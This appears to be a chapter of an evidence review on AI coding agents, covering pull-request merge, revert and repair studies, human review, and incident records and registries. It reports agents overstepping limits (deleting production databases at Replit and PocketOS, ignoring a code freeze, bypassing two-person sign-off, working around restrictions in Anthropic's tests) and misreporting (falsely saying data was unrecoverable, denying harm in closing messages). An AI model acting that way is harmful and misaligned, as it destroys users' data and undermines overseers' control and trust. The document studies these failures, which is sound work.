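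*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 71.5% of the agents' pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and had left 6.9% open when the data was collected. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) breaks the results down by agent and adds 4,027 pull requests by people from 810 of the same repositories.

| Author | Requests | Merged | Merged requests later reverted | Median lines changed |
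|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 12.5% | 76 |
| People | 4,027 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 52 |

Codex wrote 65% of the agents' requests, so the overall rate of 71.5% is largely a Codex figure. Without Codex it falls to 51%.

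Codex's lead may be partly due to how people submit its work. Its pull requests come from the developer's account, whereas Copilot and Devin open theirs from their own bot accounts. A developer can discard a poor attempt by Codex before anyone else sees it, so its poor attempts are less likely than those of Copilot or Devin to end up in the public record.

Later data on Copilot fits this explanation. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found that maintainers merged 86.6% of pull requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's work, compared with 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself. The tool was the same in both cases, but developers may also have given it different jobs.

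### What happens after a merge

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change. Codex's revert rate was about half the rate for people, and Devin's was somewhat higher than people's. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people.

The Codex result is weaker than it looks. The comparison covers 17,756 merged Codex requests, but only 9,750 requests from all agents came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones. At least 8,000 of the Codex requests must therefore have come from other repositories, where developers may revert code less often no matter who wrote it.

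Kraishan also identified reverts from the commit messages on later changes to the file each request had changed most. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so. It could also count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, which may explain why even the human rate is high, at 11.5%.

Another measure, churn, counts later changes to that file per 100 lines of the original request. The median was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code. In raw counts, Claude Code's files had only slightly fewer later changes than people's. The churn gap is much larger mainly because Claude Code's typical request was almost ten times as long. A single later change scores 1.9 after a 52-line request and 0.2 after a 495-line one.

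Kraishan searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, perhaps because its requests were so long. The rate per line of code was about the same for all the groups. But Baumann and colleagues, who used a different scanner on code from developers' own coding sessions, found more warnings per line in code that agents wrote almost entirely. No one in either study confirmed that an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

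Many faults lead to a small repair instead of a revert. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for these repairs in repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged request, they searched the next 30 days for a merged fix that touched at least one of the same files. About 23% of the agents' merges had one, but many of these fixes were unrelated to the earlier change. Using an AI judge that they checked against human labels, the researchers found that 4.5% of the agents' merges had a fix that repaired the earlier change.

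Over a period that covered both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's needed such a repair. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is decent evidence that merged agent code from 2025 needed fixing somewhat more often than people's code. However, developers who use agents heavily can also produce fixes with little effort, so they may repair small faults that others would leave alone.

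The agent that made the original change wrote 69.6% of the repairs to agents' merged changes, and people wrote 27.4%. This may help explain why Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents but the highest repair rate (5.5%). A developer who finds a fault in Codex's work can ask Codex for a patch, which may be easier than undoing the change.

### How much people review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews on all 33,596 requests in the AIDev subset:

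- 61.4% had no recorded review.
- 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents.
- 15.9% had a review in which at least one person took part.

84% of the agents' changes had no recorded human review. Someone probably read some of them anyway, since a maintainer can read and merge a change without leaving a comment.

Light review is normal for people's requests in these projects too. In repositories with requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of other people's. Many reviewers of agents' requests also directed the work. About 26% of human comments on these requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's requests.

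Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, analysed 29,585 requests from the same dataset and found that bot accounts carried out only 0.24% of the merges. By that measure, a person approved almost every change that was merged. Both findings can be true because a person can merge a change with one click, without reviewing it. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

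The person who merges an agent's change is often the one who asked for it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account opened and merged the request in 77.5% of agents' merges, compared with 57.6% of people's. Codex accounts for three-quarters of the agents' merges, so most of these cases are probably developers accepting work they had asked Codex to do. They may understand the change better than anyone else, but they aren't an independent check on it.

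Even an approval from a second person's account may not be that person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how a coding agent can submit the approval through that account.

### Whether human review makes the code better

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use the term "closed-loop review" for cases where an AI agent both writes and reviews a change, though they note that a person may also have reviewed it without appearing in their data. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared merge rates for pull requests reviewed by AI and by people. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the requests that had comments only from AI reviewers (127 of 281) and 68.4% of those that had comments only from people (804 of 1,176). They merged 63% of the requests where both had commented.

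Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers, not replace them. The advice may be good, but the gap in merge rates only weakly supports it, because people choose which requests to review. Nachuma and Zibran found that having at least one review correlated most strongly with merging, and suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that already look viable.

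This kind of choice could produce the whole gap. Suppose an AI reviewer comments on 100 requests, and a maintainer then comments on the 50 that look most promising. The maintainer merges 40 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50. The merge rate is then 80% for requests with human comments and 40% for requests with only AI comments, even if the maintainer's comments didn't improve the code.

In the real data, 20% of the requests with only AI comments were still open, twice the share for requests with only human comments. Maintainers may not have got round to some of them. The comparison also leaves out every request that a reviewer had formally approved or sent back for changes, because the AI reviewers in the data only left comments.

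Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that unhelpful AI comments contributed to the low merge rate. In 60% of the 98 requests with only AI comments that maintainers closed without merging, less than a third of the comments raised an important problem. But the researchers didn't score the comments on the requests that maintainers merged, so those comments may have been just as unhelpful.

A better test of review is whether the code needs fewer repairs later, and the results are mixed. Across all repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found slightly less review activity on the agents' merges that later needed a fix than on those that didn't. But among merges in the same repository, those with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Review is unlikely to have caused the faults. Difficult changes probably attract more comments and also break more often, which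 would hide any benefit from review.

There is better evidence that human review helps. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments people left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something elsewhere in the project. In one case, a reviewer pointed out that users would need a different existing function more often than the one the agent had documented. An agent that has looked at only part of a project can easily miss this. Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests closely. In all 30 that maintainers had merged, a reviewer had given specific feedback and the agent had acted on it.

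Those examples show how human review can improve a change, but not how often it does or whether an AI reviewer could have done the same. Human review also takes people's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. To measure the benefit of human review, a project could randomly assign agents' pull requests to human or AI reviewers and compare how often the changes are later reverted or repaired.

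### How a lead overall becomes a deficit within projects

Barrak and colleagues' study is the clearest example of how a selection effect can reverse a result. They collected 349,156 pull requests for infrastructure code, the files that define a system's servers, networks and access rights. The requests date from January 2025 to May 2026, so they cover newer agents than AIDev does.

The researchers called an agent request "disclosed" if an agent's account opened it or its description named the agent. They called it "silent" if the only sign of an agent was in the commits, the individual saved changes inside the request. Coding tools often add these signs automatically, so a silent request doesn't mean that anyone was hiding the agent.

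| | People | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Difference from people, in percentage points | | +8.5 | −2.6 |
| Adjusted for size, tool and month | | +6.2 | −4.2 |
| Also compared within the same repository | | −4.0 | −10.4 |

Overall, maintainers merged silent agents' requests at a rate 8.5 percentage points higher than people's, but within the same repository the rate was 4.0 points lower. The two results can differ because developers use silent agents more in projects that accept most requests from anyone. Maintainers merged 86.2% of people's requests in repositories with silent agents, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

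An invented example with two projects shows the arithmetic:

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's requests merged | 270 of 300 (90%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Agents' requests merged | 774 of 900 (86%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

The agents do 4 points worse in each project but 8 points better overall, because 90% of their requests go to the more lenient project. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month left most of the agents' apparent advantage in place, so a study can control for several sensible factors and still get the direction of the effect wrong.

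Comparisons of agents with and without human approval can reverse in the same way, because teams tend to stop requiring approval for the work and the agents they already trust.

The within-repository figure is more trustworthy, but it still doesn't show that agents write worse infrastructure code. Developers in the same project may use agents for different work or have different levels of experience. The "human" group probably also includes agent-written code with no trace of the agent.

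Requests can also be closed for reasons other than rejection. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers explicitly rejected only 2.8% of the silent agents' unmerged requests and 6.4% of the disclosed agents'. Most of the others were closed without a stated reason or because a newer request had replaced them. The silent agents' deficit was largest for version upgrades, at 11.6 points. The researchers read ten unmerged upgrades by silent agents and found that automated clean-up had closed four for inactivity and newer updates had replaced three others.

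The larger deficit for disclosed agents, 10.4 points, might arise because reviewers distrust anything with an AI label, or because a developer is less likely to have checked the work before it became public. The data can't separate these explanations.

Barrak and colleagues also compared the code itself, using 2,645 pairs of agent and human requests, each pair from the same repository and period. They looked for six signs of wasteful or hard-to-maintain design, such as oversized servers, and found at least one in 10.4% of the agents' requests and 10.3% of people's. The six signs don't cover security flaws or outages.

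### What a merge measures

A merge shows that someone with the authority to accept a change did so. It doesn't show that the change works, and a study of performance fixes suggests how far apart the two can be. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 requests from 2025 in which an agent tried to make software more efficient. They rebuilt 30 of the merged ones and measured the software before and after the change:

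- 18 delivered the improvement.
- 3 helped, but by less than the request had claimed.
- 9 made no significant difference or made the software slower.

In 14 of the 30, the software also behaved differently on inputs that the project's tests didn't cover. The researchers chose changes that they could rebuild and measure, so the 60% success rate may not hold for performance fixes in general. Even so, maintainers accepted at least nine changes that failed at their main purpose.

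In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line Codex change four minutes after opening it, without a written review. The change was supposed to save the results of some audio calculations so that the program wouldn't repeat them when a user zoomed in. But the code never set a value it needed to recognise the saved results, so in the usual case the program kept repeating the calculations. The fault was easy to miss because the display would presumably have looked the same.

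Developers merged 306 of these performance fixes from their own accounts. They merged 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from anyone.

Projects that had merged the smallest share of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of performance fixes by agents, compared with 84% in projects that had merged the largest share. Adding tests made no detectable difference to acceptance. A merge rate therefore reflects a project's habits and its trust in the agent as well as the quality of the code. This is a good reason to prefer later reverts and repairs as evidence, even though they miss faults that nobody has noticed.

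### How far the results carry to other work

An agent's mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo in a code repository. Automated tests can find many errors before a merge, and developers can restore the old version from the project's history afterwards. An agent that answers customers or approves insurance claims often has neither protection, so the low revert and repair rates are weak evidence about how much damage the same agents would do in those jobs.

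Almost all of these changes also waited for someone to merge them, so the studies compare careful with careless output approval and can't show what would happen if agents' changes took effect without any approval. Pull requests also don't record any damage an agent did while writing the change.

Reverting a bad change to infrastructure code may not undo the damage. An agent can propose a change to a database's settings in an ordinary pull request, and a reviewer can reject it like any other. But once someone applies the change, it may delete the database, and restoring the old settings file won't bring back the data. Barrak and colleagues tentatively estimate that about a quarter of agents' pull requests to migrate or remove infrastructure could destroy stored data or similar resources. They suggest targeted review for these changes, while ordinary changes to settings might need less.

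The repository evidence fairly strongly supports letting agents propose many kinds of code changes, as long as no change takes effect before it is merged and developers can undo it afterwards. It gives much less support for letting agents act directly on live systems, where some have done serious damage.

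## What records of agent incidents can and cannot show

Agents have deleted live databases at several companies, and the people involved have often published detailed accounts. Those accounts are the best evidence on how an agent came to have dangerous access and why nobody stopped it, but they are much poorer evidence on how often agents cause damage.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software businesses. After about nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the deletion to July 18 on its *SaaStr* page.

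Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and real use, so a destructive command that the agent ran during development affected real records. SaaStr wrote afterwards that its team had never imagined the database was shared.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and had repeatedly told the agent to leave the system alone, eleven times in capital letters. But these warnings were only text in the agent's prompt, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later admitted violating instructions not to proceed without human approval. No software was holding its commands until someone approved them, so the case is weak evidence about how well human approval works. It's better evidence for IMDA's advice to program the stop into the harness.

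The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, which was false. Lemkin recovered the data manually, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separating the databases would probably have prevented the loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

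### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, it lost its production database on April 24, 2026. The founder published an account about 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data would come back. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

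1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into login details that didn't match.
2. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
3. It used the token to ask Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, to delete a storage volume.
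4. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that the company did offer tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the easiest token to create had access to the customer's whole account. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict which systems a token covers, not which actions it permits, so a narrower token could apparently still have deleted any storage it covered.

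Two safeguards failed or were missing. PocketOS's project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands that nobody had asked for, but, like Lemkin's warnings, the rules were only text. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the older programming interface the agent used had no delay or confirmation step.

Crane's account implies that nobody approved the command, but it leaves out how PocketOS had configured Cursor's permission prompts, so it is unclear whether someone had turned off a prompt that would otherwise have appeared. A prompt might not have helped much anyway, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it held production data. A reviewer who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

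PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours. Anyone who relies only on Crane's post will count the case as permanent data loss, when the harm was probably limited to a few days of disruption and some emergency work.

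### Other cases, and what approval might have changed

Fortune (2026) describes a similar accident involving Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website for online courses. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the network, the services and a database holding years of course data, which Grigorev restored with help from Amazon's cloud support. Grigorev admitted to relying too much on the agent by letting it both make the changes and carry them out. Approval might have helped, since Grigorev knew which system was live, but Grigorev had also set up the laptop without noticing the mistake.

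An agent can also act without the approval its organisation requires. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. That access let the agent bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

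In all four cases, the agent had wide access and no person effectively approved the harmful action. Either a narrower scope or a working approval step might have prevented the damage, so the cases can't show which matters more.

### What 290 reports of file damage add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers many lesser-known cases. The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly GitHub bug reports. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

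Among the incidents and exploits with a known outcome, 40% were not fully recoverable. In 23% the user lost everything affected, and in 17% they lost part of it, such as work they hadn't yet saved to the project's history. 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. These percentages include exploits and leave out cases where nobody recorded the outcome, so they are not shares of the 158 confirmed incidents. The 40% probably overstates how often damage is permanent, because people who restore a file with one command have less reason to report the problem.

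The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Cause | Reports | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), followed an attacker's instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails failed (147), access rules too rigid (130) |
| User review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

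The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 causes per report. So in a typical case, a model made a mistake and a safeguard failed to contain it. For example, one agent was supposed to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder, which that symbol also stands for on many systems. The model made the error, but the harness contributed by running the command.

The harness appears in the most reports, but it isn't necessarily the main cause of damage. The 83 weakness reports describe flaws that had not yet hurt anyone, and people who file bug reports about a product are likely to write about its guardrails. The researchers also used an agent to label most of the reports initially, then reviewed the labels by hand.

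In 28 reports, the harness dropped an instruction when it shortened a long session to make room for new text. Even a better model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. Nobody has established that this happened at Replit.

About 42% of the incidents and exploits affected files outside the project folder, such as system settings, personal documents and passwords. Confining the agent to its project could have prevented many of those, but not the 58% that stayed inside it. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. Users who rely on the agent to report a problem will therefore often not hear about it.

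#### Whether automatic approval makes damage more likely

Users had let the agent's actions through automatically in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Whether that makes automatic approval risky depends on how common it is when nothing goes wrong. If 10% of all sessions ran that way, those sessions would be producing reports at about 3.4 times the rate of the others:

(80 ÷ 10%) ÷ (210 ÷ 90%) ≈ 3.4

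If 25% of sessions ran that way, as in Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Claude Code, the ratio would be only about 1.1. But the reports cover 13 products and start more than two years earlier, and people who report lost files may not mention their settings. The actual ratio could therefore be well above 1.1 or below 1.

The researchers also built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. With this system, users approve the output instead of most individual actions. The system still blocks sensitive reads in advance, because nobody can undo a password leak.

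### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

An account of an incident gives a cause but can't show that the damage would have been avoided without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested such causes by rebuilding incidents offline with a system they call ROGUE-AI.

They first gathered 253 reports published between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source available. Of these, 76 needed a correction and two conflicted with their sources. According to the headline of one, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

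After exclusions, 199 incidents remained. In 72 of them an agent caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Another 89 were demonstrations by researchers on products, and all but one of those involved an attacker. The demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to the accidents that make up most of the real-world cases so far. In the real-world cases, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having too much unchecked authority (21), and the most common harm was data loss (32).

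The researchers built 108 replications of 96 of the incidents. Nearly all the replications had a matched control, a version without the supposed cause. Across five models, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% of the control sessions.

In the Replit replication, running the app's tests wiped the live database because the tests and the live app shared it. Current models wiped the database this way in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions where the tests had a temporary database. This is good evidence that sharing the database can cause the deletion. It doesn't show exactly what happened to Lemkin, because the researchers didn't have the original session and may not have used the same model.

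Commercial products did better on this scenario in a small test. The researchers ran Codex and Claude Code three times each with approval prompts turned off, and neither deleted the data. Both asked for permission because of the freeze. But in another scenario, about deleting local copies of files stored in iCloud, both lost the files every time.

The replications also provide some evidence about approval. When a simulated user had to confirm actions and accepted only those the task called for, none of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions. GPT-5.6-luna completed the task in 7 of its 27 sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the simulated user always knew what to accept, so the result shows how much harm ideal approval could prevent and how much work it might leave unfinished.

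The 18% to 33% is also far above any plausible rate of damage in ordinary use, because every scenario contained a known hazard.

The agents' own explanations were unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Much of the coverage of Replit and PocketOS quoted the agents' "confessions", which the models generated when someone asked what had happened. Logs and server records are better evidence of the cause than these answers.

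#### Incidents during Anthropic's tests and internal use

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had acted on real outside systems, though not in ordinary production. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, and it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact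 minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Security tests encourage models to break into systems, so failures in them shouldn't be counted as production accidents. The cases from internal use are closer to everyday deployment, but both reports include only what Anthropic chose to look for and publish.

### The same kinds of failure with more and less autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between people and the AI system broke down. They found 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent doing more than the user thought they had delegated, or the user being unable to intervene in time. All 12 appeared at both low and high autonomy. At high autonomy, some failures harmed people who had never used the agent or involved actions that nobody could undo.

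This is a reason to doubt that keeping people involved would eliminate any of these kinds of failure. But it doesn't show that the failures are equally common at both levels, because the researchers counted only cases where something went wrong.

The study also can't compare approved and unapproved agents. Its high-autonomy group includes both agents that acted alone and agents whose proposals a person approved, because incident reports rarely record approval requirements well enough to separate the two. Its low-autonomy group includes systems that are barely agents, such as the Bing chatbot that declared its love to a journalist in 2023.

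The researchers searched two databases with three methods and still missed many relevant incidents. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out, 23 qualified. If that rate holds for the rest, they missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of all the relevant ones. None of the 23 required a new category, so the omissions affect counts of failures more than descriptions of them.

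### The Agent Incident Registry's figures on autonomy

One registry separates agents that needed approval from agents that didn't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records from 2022 to September 2026, and its main analysis covers the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, and most of the others were demonstrated weaknesses.

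The registry has four autonomy levels. An assistant acts within a request the user has just made. An approval-gated copilot needs explicit confirmation before a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps by itself within a task a user gave it, as Replit's agent did. A fully autonomous agent keeps acting without a person approving its actions as it takes them. An example is a bot that writes and publishes posts in response to whatever it reads.

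Realised harm appears in 8% of the approval-gated records and 54% of the fully autonomous ones. Splitting the records by how each case became public weakens the apparent evidence for approval. In the table, "2 of 3" means two of three records involved realised harm.

| How the case became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
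| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness disclosed to the vendor | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |
| Share with realised harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share of records from the field | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

The first two rows, attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, are records from the field. Their share of each group is almost the same as the share with realised harm, because field records nearly always involve harm, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never do. So the 8% and the 54% mainly reflect where the records came from. The approval-gated group has only two field records, and both involved harm.

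#### What happens after adjustment

Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every autonomy level had the same mix of sources as the full catalogue. Of the 487 records, 110 are attacks or attempts in the wild, 92 are failures without an attacker, 199 are disclosures and 86 are research demonstrations. For each autonomy level, the adjusted share is:

Σ (source's share of the catalogue × share of that source's records with realised harm)

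Across the full catalogue, the adjusted shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The adjustment reduces the gap between approval-gated and fully autonomous agents from 46 percentage points to 4. The raw shares come from the 336 records, but using those records for the adjustment too gives similar shares of 35%, 41%, 33% and 43% respectively.

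These adjusted figures are fragile. For approval-gated agents in the 336 records, the calculation is:

(110 ÷ 487) × 100% + (92 ÷ 487) × 100% ≈ 41%

Each 100% figure is based on a single record. If the one attack in the wild had been a near miss, the adjusted share would have been 19%.

The adjustment could also hide a real danger. If an autonomous agent deletes a company's data, the registry classifies the incident as a failure in the field because the agent did the damage. If autonomy leads to more such accidents, the fully autonomous group will have more records from the field, and giving every group the same mix removes that difference. The adjusted figures therefore can't show that autonomy makes no difference, just as the raw figures can't show that it makes agents more dangerous.

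#### Why neither set of figures is a failure rate

The registry's harm shares are percentages of published records, not of all agent runs, so they change when researchers publish more. If researchers published 100 more demonstrations of attacks on fully autonomous agents, none with realised harm, the share with realised harm for those agents would fall from 54% to 20% (32 of 159), although the agents would be no safer. One security research site already lowers the overall share from 31% to 24%, because it supplied 75 of the 336 records and none involved realised harm.

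The small number of approval-gated cases from the field is also ambiguous. People may be stopping most harmful actions, or few agents may really have to wait for approval. Logs of how often people use each arrangement could help distinguish these explanations, but the registry has no such data.

The way the researchers assigned autonomy levels makes this worse. They coded the authority an agent exercised in the event, regardless of what its maker had advertised. Lemkin wanted Replit's agent to ask first, but it ran several consequential commands without approval, so they coded it as semi-autonomous. That is a sensible description of the event, but when an approval rule fails because nothing enforces it, the case counts against autonomous agents and not against approval.

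Kumar and colleagues work at Anaconda, which sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge this as a conflict of interest in how they collected and coded the records. One person made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so there is no independent measure of the labels' consistency. The researchers do warn readers against using the registry to estimate failure rates or the effect of safeguards, even though the raw contrast between 8% and 54% would help a security company promote its products.

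Missing information would limit the registry even if its labels were perfect. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked. How much access the agent had to tools is unknown for all 487, so nobody can use the registry to compare autonomous and human-approved agents with similar access. Organisations that run agents are better placed to make that comparison because they can record every run, including what the agent could access and whether a person approved its actions.

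## Reports from companies and public pilots

Few organisations that run agents publish records of what each agent could access, what people approved and what went wrong. Company reports usually give a saving in time or money and leave out the errors. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looks at agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and other businesses outside technology, and warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

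Companies also choose which projects to write about. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. Some of those may have been good ideas that ran out of budget. But published success stories mostly come from the projects that survive, and luck alone can make those projects look impressive. If a company runs 100 projects whose results average no change in output, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best 12 will still show an average gain of about 17 points.

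This publication bias affects both designs, probably in different ways. A bank has good reason to stress that its staff make the decisions, because regulators read its reports, while a company that sells agents has reason to stress how much the agents do alone. Company reports are therefore better evidence of how a design works than of how much it improves results.

### Agents that prepare work for a person's decision

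At Duke Energy, a US electricity company, agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the power grid. Engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica gives no time or error figures for the system, so the example shows how it is designed but not yet how well it works.

DBS, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft credit memos, the documents used to request approval of a loan. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the agents perform more than 70 tasks, drawing on annual reports, industry research and the bank's own records. After a pilot with 150 employees, DBS extended the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers. According to IBS Intelligence, these managers refine the drafts using their knowledge of the client and the industry, and remain responsible for the final analysis.

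DBS estimates that credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it wants to cut that by at least 30%. Meeting the target exactly would free at most 12% of the manager's working time:

0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

That would be a substantial gain for a bank with 1,500 users, but it is a target. On its website, DBS describes a major improvement in memo writing but gives no figure.

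Managers who start from a finished draft may miss what they used to learn about the borrower by collecting the figures themselves. Reviewers in the Microsoft experiments missed nearly half of the agents' wrong answers, though bankers know their clients and may well do better. DBS could test this by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many reach the final memo, which would be faster than waiting years to see which loans go bad.

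Technicians at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, investigate faults by asking questions of an agent with access to live data from the equipment. The company reports that in an internal benchmark, a diagnostic procedure that had taken 20 minutes took about 20 seconds.

Making diagnosis sixty times faster speeds up the whole job by much less. If a service call lasts two hours, the agent saves at most 16% of that time, and less if the technician checks the answer. The benchmark figure also doesn't measure how often the diagnosis was right, and a wrong diagnosis could waste a technician's afternoon even if it arrives in 20 seconds.

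### Utah's plan to withdraw approval in stages

Utah has the most carefully documented plan for removing human approval from an agent. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company. State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah can temporarily suspend rules for companies testing AI products.

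The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the patient in a national prescription database, in case a doctor has since changed the prescription.
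3. The chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. The system applies clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

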